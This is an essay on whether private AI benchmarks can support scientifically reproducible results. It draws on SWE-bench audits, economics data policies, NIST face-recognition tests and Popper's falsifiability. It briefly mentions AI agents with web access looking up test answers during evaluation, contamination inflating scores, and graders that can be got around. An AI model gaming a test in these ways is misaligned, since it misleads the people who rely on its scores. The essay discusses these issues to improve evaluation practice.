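# Whether Private AI Benchmarks Are Compatible with Scientific Reproducibility

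## Private benchmarks and the dispute over them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems, or projects that would take an engineer days. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release new models. Cruz and Aji note in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) that rankings increasingly influence which models organisations deploy, which safety claims people trust and where research money goes.

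A private benchmark is one whose keeper withholds some or all of the tasks from the public. The keeper is the organisation that holds the tasks and controls who may run them. Such benchmarks have multiplied as AI companies have begun training their models on most of the public internet, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting scores count as scientific evidence. Critics object that outsiders cannot check a score on tasks they cannot read. Defenders answer that published tasks soon end up in the next model's training data, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on those tasks.

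### From tasks to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and a criterion for success, a trial as one attempt at the task, and a grader as the program, AI model or person that judges the attempt. Two layers of software surround the model being tested. One hands out the tasks, records every attempt and adds up the results. The other, which engineers call a scaffold, lets the model act by repeatedly passing its commands to a computer and returning the output until the model stops.

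SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how the parts of a benchmark work together. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change to the code. The grader then runs two sets of automatic tests, one to confirm that the change fixes the bug and one to confirm that it breaks nothing else. The model solves the problem only if the changed code passes every test, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

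Most of these parts can change the score while the model stays the same. The research institute Epoch AI says that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. The score also depends on what counts as a pass. A model that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, but at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time.

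Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test tasks or their answers, in training or during the test itself, which raises its score without raising its ability. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam, because even students who don't memorise the answers will do better than those who never saw them. The company found a clear case in its own model GPT-5.2. To pass one SWE-bench Verified task, a model had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named this setting and correctly placed it around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks.

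Exposure can also happen during a test, if an AI agent with web access looks up the answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, counts this as a threat even to benchmarks that were uncontaminated when they were built. Exposure can affect scores considerably. Cruz and Aji report that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a new imitation of one school-mathematics benchmark.

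### Degrees of privacy

Most benchmarks fall between fully open and fully secret. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) propose access labels for a registry of benchmarks. With one addition, these labels give six degrees of openness.

Anyone can download the problems, tests and reference solutions of a fully public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. Other public benchmarks withhold the answers. In SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing contests, organisers release the test questions only while a contest is running, and they score the entries themselves against answers that contestants cannot see.

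A partly held-out benchmark has a public set for developers to practise on and a private set for the real measurement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as common. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 1,865 tasks. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, publishes 731 of them, draws another 276 from the private code of startups, and holds back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have fitted their models too closely to the public ones.

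Some authors share their tasks on request, so that other researchers can repeat the work while the tasks stay off the open web. Vintar and colleagues define this category but give no examples. Tests that draw on patient records would probably fit, since privacy law already limits who may read those records.

Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards are fully closed. Outsiders can see only the broad subject of each test, a general description of the method, and the scores. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues class them among the most secretive benchmarks in the field.

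Some benchmarks rely on replacing questions before models can train on them. LiveBench replaces questions every month, using recent sources that older models cannot have trained on. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRoll, which combines renewal with temporary secrecy. Its tests are new for each round, confidential until the round begins, and public afterwards.

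The word "private" also blurs a distinction central to Truong and colleagues' paper, between a benchmark's content and its design. The content is the tasks, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is what the makers want the benchmark to measure, how they produced the tasks, and the evidence that the benchmark measures what they intended. An organisation can keep one secret and publish the other. The College Board, which runs the SAT, the American university entrance test, keeps its live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications of the test and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Different parts of the content can also be handled differently. At Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the prompts change constantly, but the formula that turns votes into rankings is public and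 fixed.

### Who keeps the tasks

Some AI companies keep private benchmarks to test their own models. They need tests that can still tell their newest systems apart, and OpenAI uses the results in decisions about safety and release. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and would invest in privately written tests, citing GDPval, for which professionals write tasks from their own fields. A company also gains from a high score, because evaluations help shape the opinions of clients and investors, as Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*.

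Data vendors are a second kind of private benchmark provider. A vendor such as Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and already employs experts who can write hard questions. Running a widely watched leaderboard raises the vendor's standing with those same companies, which gives it a conflict of interest.

A non-profit evaluator has no model or training data to sell. Cruz and Aji cite the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, among the groups that keep a private test set alongside a public one. The Center probably gains influence from this, along with the grants that influence attracts. Any curator of a private benchmark gains influence. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) states that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

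Governments have begun to keep test tasks private too. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published the plan for a programme in which owners of unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. The programme opened with results from one model on three tests, which NIST's *FAQs* list as quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. Data owners get careful measurements without building the testing systems themselves. NIST can act as a neutral host and measure models on data that the owners don't want to post online, eventually including sensitive government information.

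### A score of 62%

Suppose that an AI company announces that its new model solved 93 of 150 unpublished research-engineering tasks (62%). Research engineering is the practical side of AI research, such as writing the code that trains a model or finding out why an experiment failed. The company wrote the tasks, chose the scaffold, ran the model and graded the results. It publishes the score and a one-paragraph description.

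Even a reader who trusts the company completely cannot tell exactly what the number means. If "solved" means at least one success in three attempts, and all the tasks are equally hard for the model, then 62% corresponds to a success rate of about 28% per attempt. If it means three successes out of three, the rate per attempt is about 85%. The company could resolve this by saying in one sentence which definition it used. But readers would need to see the tasks, or hear from someone who has read them, to learn whether they are hard, whether they resemble a research engineer's work, and whether the grader ever rejects a correct solution.

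### The two arguments and the view between them

The case against private benchmarks is that other people must be able to check a scientific result. They can't check a benchmark score without the tasks, and the tasks in a private benchmark are not public. By this argument, the 62% score is not yet a scientific result, however honest the company is.

Critics can point to SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. In one, the instructions showed a single leading space in the required output but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI could audit these tasks because they were public, but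 an outsider would need the keeper's consent to audit the withheld ones. If the 150 tasks in the example were faulty at the same rate, about 45 would be broken, and readers of the announcement would not know.

People who hold this view can accept that contamination happens. Truong and colleagues report that some of these people would manage it by continually writing new tasks and publishing those too.

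Supporters of private benchmarks argue that a score is evidence of ability only if the model has not already seen the tasks. Models do encounter published tasks, either in training or on the web during the test, so supporters conclude that only unpublished tasks can give meaningful scores. According to an announcement for a session at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, if a model has never seen a benchmark, contamination becomes "impossible by design". On this view, releasing the 150 tasks would let everyone check the 62% score but would spoil the test for the next model.

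The two arguments are compatible. If both are sound, no fixed set of tasks can give scores that outsiders can check and that also stay meaningful for long.

Official guidance has not settled whether secrecy or outside verification should take priority. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination. It also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where they can, and warns against conclusions that third parties cannot properly verify. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

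The middle view is that people can check a score without seeing the tasks, or by seeing them only later, which the critics deny. Truong and colleagues would publish a benchmark's design and keep its content private. Cruz and Aji would have organisers seal the tasks until every entrant has submitted a frozen model, then run all the models on the same software, and release the tasks and the code after scoring. Under the middle view, the company in the example might keep its 150 tasks private but publish how it made them and which ones each model passed, and let an outside auditor read the tasks and rerun a sample.

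## What reproducibility means and the exceptions science already allows

Scientists use "reproducible" for several kinds of check, and a private benchmark prevents only some of them, although critics object that outsiders cannot reproduce a score on secret tasks. Economists, exam boards and government laboratories have also worked for years with results based on secret material, and they have different rules about who checks those results.

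### Same data or new data

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study requested by Congress, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. For example, an economist might rerun another's program on the same census file and get the same table. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data, as when a third economist surveys different households and finds the same pattern.

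The Academies set a stricter standard for reproduction than for replication. Rerunning the same code on the same data should in many cases give exactly the same numbers, although some kinds of research allow a range of variation. A replication can fail even when the original study was careful, because people, cells and samples differ. The result of a single replication therefore neither proves nor refutes a finding. In the replication projects that the Academies reviewed, success rates ranged from fewer than one study in five to more than three in four.

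A result can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong, because rerunning code that contains an unnoticed error gives the same wrong answer. For example, anyone who reruns the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro also reruns the roughly 30% that OpenAI judged to be broken.

### Competing vocabularies

Older computing papers often use these two words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Until 2020, its definitions were the reverse of the Academies'. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping them to match other fields. A result now counts as "reproduced" if an independent group obtains it with the authors' own code and data, and as "replicated" if the group obtains it with materials it developed completely independently.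 ACM also defines a weaker standard, repeatability, which requires only that the original team can obtain its own result again.

The Academies' sense of "reproducible" goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who wanted computational research to be so well documented that a non-expert could judge its reproducibility. "A clerk can do it," he wrote in 1992 (quoted in Plesser, 2018, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*). *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* calls this definition too narrow, since running the original code again is only one small part of the scientific method.

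Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, tried to end the confusion by specifying whether methods, results or inferences are reproducible. Methods reproducibility means that researchers give enough detail about their procedures and data for someone else to repeat the work exactly. Results reproducibility means that an independent study, matched as closely as possible to the original, gets the same results. Inferential reproducibility means that scientists draw the same conclusions from a replication or from a reanalysis of the original study. Inferential reproducibility can fail when the other two succeed because, as Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) points out, scientists may agree on the findings and still disagree about what to conclude from them.

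### Checking 93 out of 150

These distinctions apply directly to the company that announced a score of 93 out of 150 on its own unpublished research-engineering tasks.

| Kind of check | What it involves here | Who can do it while the tasks are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the result | The company runs the same model on the same 150 tasks again | The company |
| Reproducing the result | Someone else runs the same model, scaffold and grader on the same 150 tasks | Only people the company admits |
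| Replicating the result | Someone else writes new research-engineering tasks and runs the same model on them | Anyone with access to the model |
| Reanalysing the result | Someone else looks again at the original tasks and attempts to see whether they support the company's conclusion | Only people the company admits |

Repeating the test shows how much the score varies, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the model always solves the same 93 tasks and never solves the other 57, every run gives 62%. But if it has a 62% chance of solving each task, the number it solves varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about six tasks, or four percentage points. The company could publish the scores from five runs without revealing anything about the tasks.

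Secrecy prevents outsiders from reproducing the result without the company's permission. The company could admit an auditor, but it would be unlikely to choose a competitor or a hostile critic. Methods reproducibility suffers less, because the company can describe its scaffold, the number of attempts and any limit on time or spending while withholding only the tasks and the grading details that would reveal them. The need to protect the tasks therefore does not explain why an announcement would be only one paragraph long.

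Another research group can still attempt a replication by writing its own 150 tasks, buying access to the model and running the test, all without seeing the company's private material. If the new score is 40%, lower than the company reported, the company's figure may have been inflated or the second group may have written harder tasks. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the company chose and wrote its own tasks, so interpreting a replication depends on how much of the benchmark's design the company has published.

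Chance also makes the two scores harder to compare. Even if both groups drew their tasks at random from the same large pool, a second score anywhere from about 51% to 73% would be statistically consistent with the first. A much larger second set would only narrow that range to about eight points on either side of the first score, because the original sample has just 150 tasks. A replication of this size could detect a large exaggeration in the original score, but not one of five points.

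A subcommittee of the National Science Foundation, quoted in Scientifically Sound, called reproducibility "a minimum necessary condition for a finding to be believable and informative". The 62% score fails that standard, but the standard looks too strict for a finding that other people have replicated. If three unconnected groups wrote their own research-engineering tasks and the model solved about 60% of each set, most researchers would accept that the model could do such work at roughly that rate, even if nobody outside the company had read the original 150 tasks. Until someone does those studies, readers have to trust the company's report.

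### Models that change or disappear

Publishing the tasks does not guarantee reproducibility. The 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified are public, but a score on them also depends on the model. Many leading models are closed, meaning the developer runs them on its own computers and sells access without giving users a copy. If the developer changes the model but keeps its name, a researcher who reruns the 500 problems a year later is testing a different system. If the developer withdraws the model, no outsider can rerun the test.

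Other computational research has a milder form of this problem. Allison (2019), in slides on the Academies' study, lists "obsolescence of the digital artifacts" among the causes of non-reproducibility. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* warns that the same code can give different results on a different system, and that the data source may have changed since the original study. A careful researcher can usually guard against this by archiving the old software and data, but only the developer can archive a closed model.

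A closed model's score on a public benchmark can be reproduced only while the developer keeps that exact version available, so anyone who rejects private benchmarks because outsiders cannot rerun them should also object to many scores on public ones. Testers can partly remedy this by saving and publishing everything the model produced, such as its 500 proposed code changes, so that other people can grade those again after the model has gone. They could catch a grading error, but they could not confirm that the model produced the answers.

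### Why it matters who can check

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), gave an influential account of the unwritten rules that scientists hold one another to. Several of these rules are relevant to whether it matters that any outsider can rerun a test that someone competent has already rerun.

Merton called one of these rules "communism", meaning that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," Merton wrote, and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, whom other scientists admired for his talent but faulted for leaving important discoveries unpublished. The rule supports critics of private benchmarks less than it first appears to, because Merton was writing about the duty to communicate findings. A company that announces a 62% score has done that, even if it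 withholds the material behind the score.

Merton's account of why scientists rarely cheat gives the critics a better argument. He saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought it likelier that they rarely cheat because fellow experts can verify their results, which puts them under "rigorous policing". If he is right, a field's honesty depends partly on its members being able to check one another's work, and a company that profits from a high score and controls who can check it is outside the system that keeps other researchers honest. The company may be truthful, but readers lack one of their usual reasons for assuming so.

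Two more of Merton's rules support this. Organised scepticism means that scientists should suspend judgement until they have examined a claim by empirical and logical standards. Universalism means that they should apply the same standards to every claim, whoever makes it. A reader breaks that rule by accepting the 62% because the company has a good name, or by dismissing it because the company sells AI.

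Reproducibility requires that competent people outside the claimant's control be able to check every result, even if not every member of the public can.

### Confidential data in economics

Official standards already allow some secrecy. The National Academies ask researchers to share their data, methods and computing environment "unless such information is restricted by nonpublic data policies". They mention patient records as material that researchers cannot legally share. Their recommendation does not specify what should replace the missing data. Economists often work with tax files and company accounts, so they have had to settle that question in detail.

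The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the field's leading journals, normally requires authors to publish their data and code before it accepts a paper. AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, allows an exception when valid constraints outside the authors' control prevent them from publishing the data. Those authors must still publish the code, preserve the data and code for at least five years, help people who try to replicate the work, and document where the data came from. They must also explain in a separate statement how an independent researcher could get the data, including the likely cost and waiting time. The AEA's principle is that access should be "nonexclusive to the authors", so an offer to supply data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets it.

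The association also tests whether the code works. Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, who became its first data editor in 2018, runs a laboratory that now handles about 400 articles a year. According to the AEA Data Editor, the laboratory has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports on them. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all the checks, much as Claerbout said a clerk could.

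When the laboratory cannot get the data, someone who already has access can run the code instead. Under the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, this person must have had no part in the research, disclose any conflicts of interest, and take all code and instructions from the authors' archive, not from the authors. This person must also report any communication with the authors.

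Some organisations specialise in this work, including cascad, a French non-profit that Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon founded in 2019. Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* describes its procedure. A verifier checks that the authors' materials are complete, rebuilds their computing environment, runs all the code, and compares every regenerated number and curve with those in the manuscript. The verifier's report goes to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper passes. At the time of writing, cascad had done about 80 such checks for the journals of the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society. It also works inside CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential government data. More than 30 projects there have gone through certification, each in a secure environment separate from the researchers' own.

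These checks catch many problems. Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce articles from an AEA journal that had required authors to share data since 2005. Where the data were not confidential, they succeeded in 68 of 162 attempts (42%). In another project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. Pérignon reports that when cascad reran the teams' code on the same raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Most failures come from missing files, missing instructions and bugs, so a failed attempt does not mean that the original finding was false. But the figures are a reason not to prefer public material automatically, since a result on confidential data that an outsider has rerun may be better supported than one on public data that nobody has tried to rerun.

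An equivalent check on the 62% score would have an outsider rerun the model on the 150 tasks with the same scaffold and confirm that it solves about 93 of them. This would not assess whether the tasks were any good. Journals leave that kind of judgement to their scientific reviewers, who do not take part in the rerun.

Private AI benchmarks also differ from restricted economic data in two ways. An economist who uses tax records usually cannot publish them, because a government agency controls them and the law protects the taxpayers, whereas an AI company that wrote its own tasks could publish them. Other economists can apply to the agency for access, but the company alone decides who may see its tasks, an arrangement the AEA generally refuses to accept.

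Economists and AI companies also have different reasons for secrecy. Economists protect the people described in the data, which remains just as useful after another researcher reads it. An AI company protects its test, which becomes less useful if models train on it. That reason lasts only until the company stops using the benchmark, whereas taxpayers still need privacy after a study ends. The economics precedent therefore gives a company little excuse for keeping tasks secret after retiring them.

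### The SAT's secret questions

The SAT is closer to a private AI benchmark in one respect, because its secrecy protects the test itself. The College Board supervises the exam and forbids candidates to disclose live questions. Outsiders can still study whether SAT scores are a valid measure, even though they cannot reproduce a student's score.

They can do so because other people's records can confirm or contradict the test's predictions. Truong and colleagues note that the studies comparing scores with university grades follow students over time and cover different demographic groups. The College Board publishes these studies itself, which is a weakness, but universities award the grades and have no need to make the SAT look good. Measurement specialists also review how individual questions perform and whether scores stay consistent from one sitting to the next, and a service called ACES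 supports independent checks of validity.

There is not yet anything like a university transcript to check the 62% score against. To produce one, researchers would have to track models with different scores in real engineering teams and measure how much useful work each one did. The College Board can study the same students for four years, but a developer may replace a model before the results of such a study come in.

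The College Board also differs from the company in the example because it writes the exam but does not take it. The company did the equivalent of writing the exam, taking it and marking the answers. It did so in private and published only the overall result.

After an exam, a student may also remember only a handful of questions imperfectly and share them with a few friends. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than exams for people, because a stored question can end up in the training data of every later model.

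### Face recognition tests at NIST

NIST has tested face recognition software on secret photographs for about two decades, in a programme long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist, described the procedure in AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*. Developers send NIST their software in compiled form, which is hard to read. NIST runs it on the photographs, which the developers cannot see, and calculates the error rates.

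NIST publishes almost everything except the photographs. Its *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* sets out in advance what the software must do and how it must connect to NIST's own. Any organisation in the world can enter for free. When NIST opened the test to entries all year round, it limited each developer to one submission every 120 days, according to ID Tech Wire, a trade publication. This limit makes it harder to learn about the hidden images by submitting many slightly different versions and comparing their scores. After testing, NIST reports standard measures, such as how often a program mistakes two people for one.

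The programme has also produced findings the developers had no commercial reason to publicise. In 2019, NIST reported how accuracy differed between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people.

No outsider can reproduce these results, because NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a test ends. People rely on them anyway, which Truong and colleagues attribute to NIST's lack of a commercial stake, its use of the same data for every entrant, and scrutiny of its methods by researchers and government agencies. This is the strongest precedent for private benchmarks, since it shows that an institution can keep its test material secret for years and still produce results that a whole industry accepts. NIST also avoids the problem of changing models, because it holds a fixed copy of each program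 and can run it again.

The precedent applies only partly to AI models. In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or don't, and the correct answer is on record. It is harder to judge whether a model has completed a week-long engineering project, so readers need more information about the grader than NIST needs to give about its photographs.

The other difference is where the test takes place. NIST receives the software and runs it on secret images that it never releases. Most leading AI models are hosted remotely, so an evaluator must send the full text of every task to the developer's computers. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can record the tasks there and might later train on them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator usually cannot check whether the developer complies. Scale AI responds by excluding models that may have been exposed to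 its questions in earlier tests.

Having a neutral body write and keep the 150 tasks would therefore only partly remedy the company's conflict of interest. The neutral body could mark the answers honestly and publish its methods, as NIST does. But the company would receive all 150 tasks in the first test, and their secrecy would then depend on the company's promise not to use them. To work as NIST does, the neutral body would need to run a copy of the model on its own machines, or use secure hardware that hid the tasks from the company while the model worked on them.

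## Whether unpublished tasks make a claim unfalsifiable

Some critics of AI companies argue that a claim is not scientific at all if nobody else could refute it, a stronger objection than that outsiders cannot reproduce a result. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, bases this argument on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement must be refutable. Mossel adds that refutability "requires full disclosure and transparency", so that other people can replicate or reproduce the experiment.

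Mossel criticizes reports that language models have made new scientific discoveries by reasoning, rather than private benchmarks. AI companies keep their training data secret, and researchers who announce such a discovery generally leave out their conversation with the model. Mossel argues that without this material nobody can tell whether the model worked out a proof or repeated one from its training data.

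Critics of private benchmarks tend to use milder words than "unfalsifiable". Truong and colleagues write that researchers "cannot independently verify results" on Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards or analyse errors on particular questions. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list closed evaluation data among "irreproducible research practices", but also list private benchmarks among the defences against bad practice. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tried to verify 61 public claims by 12 model developers, using only what the developers had released with them, and could directly verify 21%. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the procedure, both of which developers could fix without publishing any tasks, and lack of access to the material behind the test.

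"Unfalsifiable" is a stronger word than "unverifiable" or "irreproducible". Someone may yet show that an unverified claim is false, but an unfalsifiable claim is compatible with anything that could happen. Applied to private benchmarks, Mossel's argument would be that other people must be able to refute a scientific claim, and that they cannot refute a score without running the model on the tasks. Since the keeper will not give them the tasks, the score would not be a scientific claim.

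Mossel would count a discovery by an AI system as scientifically valid only if the public had the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the complete record of prompts and answers. By that standard, a closed model's score would be unscientific even on a public benchmark. Private tasks also partly address Mossel's own worry, because a model is less likely to have memorised answers that nobody has posted.

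### What Popper required

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper illustrated falsifiability with two statements about the weather. He counted "It will rain here tomorrow" as empirical because a dry day would refute it, but not "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather could refute.

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines falsifiability more exactly. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out at least one statement about a possible observation, and he calls such statements the theory's potential falsifiers. He writes that logic may help to decide whether a statement is testable, but that it has nothing to do with "whether anyone exerts himself to test it".

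By this definition, the company's score of 93 out of 150 is falsifiable, because company records showing that the model had passed only 70 tasks would refute it. Secrecy limits who can check the records, but the claim could still be refuted by anyone with access to them. A vaguer announcement, such as "our model performs strongly on demanding research tasks", rules out almost nothing, so publishing all 150 tasks would not make it much easier to refute.

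Popper cared who could do the testing, but he treated this as a rule for scientists, separate from the logical definition of falsifiability. He said scientists should admit only statements that are "intersubjectively testable", meaning that different people can test them. His supreme rule was that no other rule of scientific procedure may protect a statement from falsification. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he called an experience public "if everybody who takes the trouble can repeat it". A score on secret tasks does not meet this standard, because the company can refuse anyone access.

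Critics can therefore cite Popper in support of the premise that other people must be able to refute a claim, as long as they criticize secrecy as a breach of scientific practice and not as a logical flaw in the claim.

They can also draw on Popper's account of refutation. He held that only a reproducible effect can refute a theory, since "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". It would be odd to hold favourable results to a lower standard. On that reasoning, the 62% score is falsifiable but is weak evidence until someone outside the company gets a similar result.

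### A score and an ability

The company's announcement could support a narrow claim, that this model solved 93 of these 150 tasks on this occasion, or a broad one, that the model can do research engineering. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a proposed checklist for research papers. Researchers can limit themselves to reporting that a model "behaved in a specific way at one specific time", but if they attribute an ability to the model, even by implication, they are making a general claim.

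For the narrow claim, the premise that nobody can refute a score without the tasks is roughly right. Outsiders could catch an impossible figure, such as 62.5% on 150 tasks that the model either passed or failed, because 93 passes give 62.0% and 94 give 62.7%. To find a subtler error, they would need the tasks, or at least the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. But the tasks need not stay secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes that keepers retire old tests and release them for auditing. If the company did that while it still offered the same model, anyone could rerun the 150 tasks.

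Most readers care more about the broad claim, which outsiders can test without seeing the company's tasks. If the model can do research engineering, it should succeed at tasks that other people write, and engineers who give it real projects should get working results. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on openness, already allows for this kind of check. It counts an evaluation as reproducible by outsiders if the developer has published the data or described them well enough for someone else to build "a reasonable facsimile". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further, arguing for replacing fixed, reproducible benchmarks with "repeatable processes and procedures", and for choosing robustness over reproducibility if evaluators cannot have both.

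Outsiders can run such tests only if they can use the model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls lack of access the most fundamental barrier to independent evaluation. If a developer has never released a model, outsiders have only the scores it chooses to publish. Withholding the model therefore makes a broad claim much harder to test than withholding the tasks does.

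The claim must also be specific enough to be proved false. "The model can do research engineering" rules out very little. If the model failed at a hundred projects, the company could answer that it can do others, or that the testers gave it poor instructions. The second answer would often be plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. The report raises this as a problem for ruling out dangerous abilities, but the same difficulty makes a company's claims about what its model can do hard to refute.

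Popper thought that scientific laws tell us more when they forbid more. The company could say, for instance, that with a given scaffold and budget its model completes at least half of the projects a research engineer would finish in a week. It could also say in advance which outside result would make it withdraw the claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and "what would change their mind". The company could do all of this without revealing a task.

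### When two tests disagree

If another research group's own tasks give a much lower score, such as 40%, the company can reply that those tasks were harder. Critics can argue that secrecy protects the broad claim too, because the company can give the same answer to any outside score and nobody else can compare the two sets of tasks.

Philosophers call this general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. Anyone who expected the model to score about 62% on the second set assumed that it had the ability the company described, that the two sets were equally hard, that both groups gave the model a similar scaffold and budget, and that both graders judged correctly.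 The 40% score shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Popper accepted the logical point. "No conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," he wrote, because its defenders can always call the results unreliable or the discrepancy only apparent. He answered with a rule of conduct that lets defenders add an assumption to save their theory only if this does not make the theory harder to test. Ideally, the revised theory should rule out more than before. He also concluded that to tell whether a theory is empirical, we have to look at how people treat it when a result goes against it, as well as at its logical form.

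The company's reply could satisfy that rule. Suppose it says the second group's tasks were harder because they would take an engineer a week, while its own would take a day. If that is right, the model should do worse on the longer tasks within each set, and the gap should shrink when people compare tasks of similar length. Outsiders could check this if both groups published each task's length and whether the model passed it.

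If the company responds to an outside score by saying only that its own tasks are different, it could give the same answer whether the score was 40%, 20% or 5%. A company that keeps answering this way makes its broad claim unfalsifiable in practice, because it would let no outside score count against the claim.

People also have such disputes about public benchmarks, but they have a way to settle them. Leech and colleagues report that Llama-65b, a model from Meta, scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, when testers used one evaluation program than when they used two others. The programs formatted the prompts in subtly different ways. Outsiders could find the cause because they could read the questions and the code. If MMLU had been private, only its keeper and people the keeper gave access to could have compared the prompts.

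The Duhem–Quine problem also arises with public tasks, but secrecy removes the usual ways of dealing with it. The criteria in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* partly address this. Under them, a developer who withholds the data should still describe the procedure well enough that "any discrepancies with the developer's results can be resolved". A one-paragraph announcement would fall far short of this standard.

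### Faulty questions

Critics have another objection, which applies even if a claim based on unpublished tasks is falsifiable. Large tests contain mistakes, and outsiders can find them only by reading the questions. Bansal and Maini count finding such mistakes among the advantages of open test sets, which let other researchers "reproduce, assess and improve" them.

Outside readers have found many errors in public benchmarks. Leech and colleagues report that more than 9% of MMLU is erroneous, including 57% of its virology section, and that 36% of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, has syntax errors. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also relied on public tasks.

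Mistakes are especially hard to spot in the most difficult tasks, because every model fails them whether or not they are broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no AI agent had solved in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work done by typing commands into a computer. It found that 78 were credible examples of unsolved tasks, while the other 47 (38%) needed repair, exclusion or more evidence. For the 78, the audit established that a working solution existed and that there was no visible fault in the test environment or obvious way around the grader, but it did not prove that the tasks were intrinsically hard.

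Test makers can make this worse by selecting tasks that models fail. According to *Benchmarking is Broken*, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five chosen models all got wrong. This filter tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, since a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. AI companies also have a reason to select hard tasks, because they want private benchmarks on which their newest models still score differently. Outsiders have no grounds for assuming that private benchmarks contain fewer mistakes.

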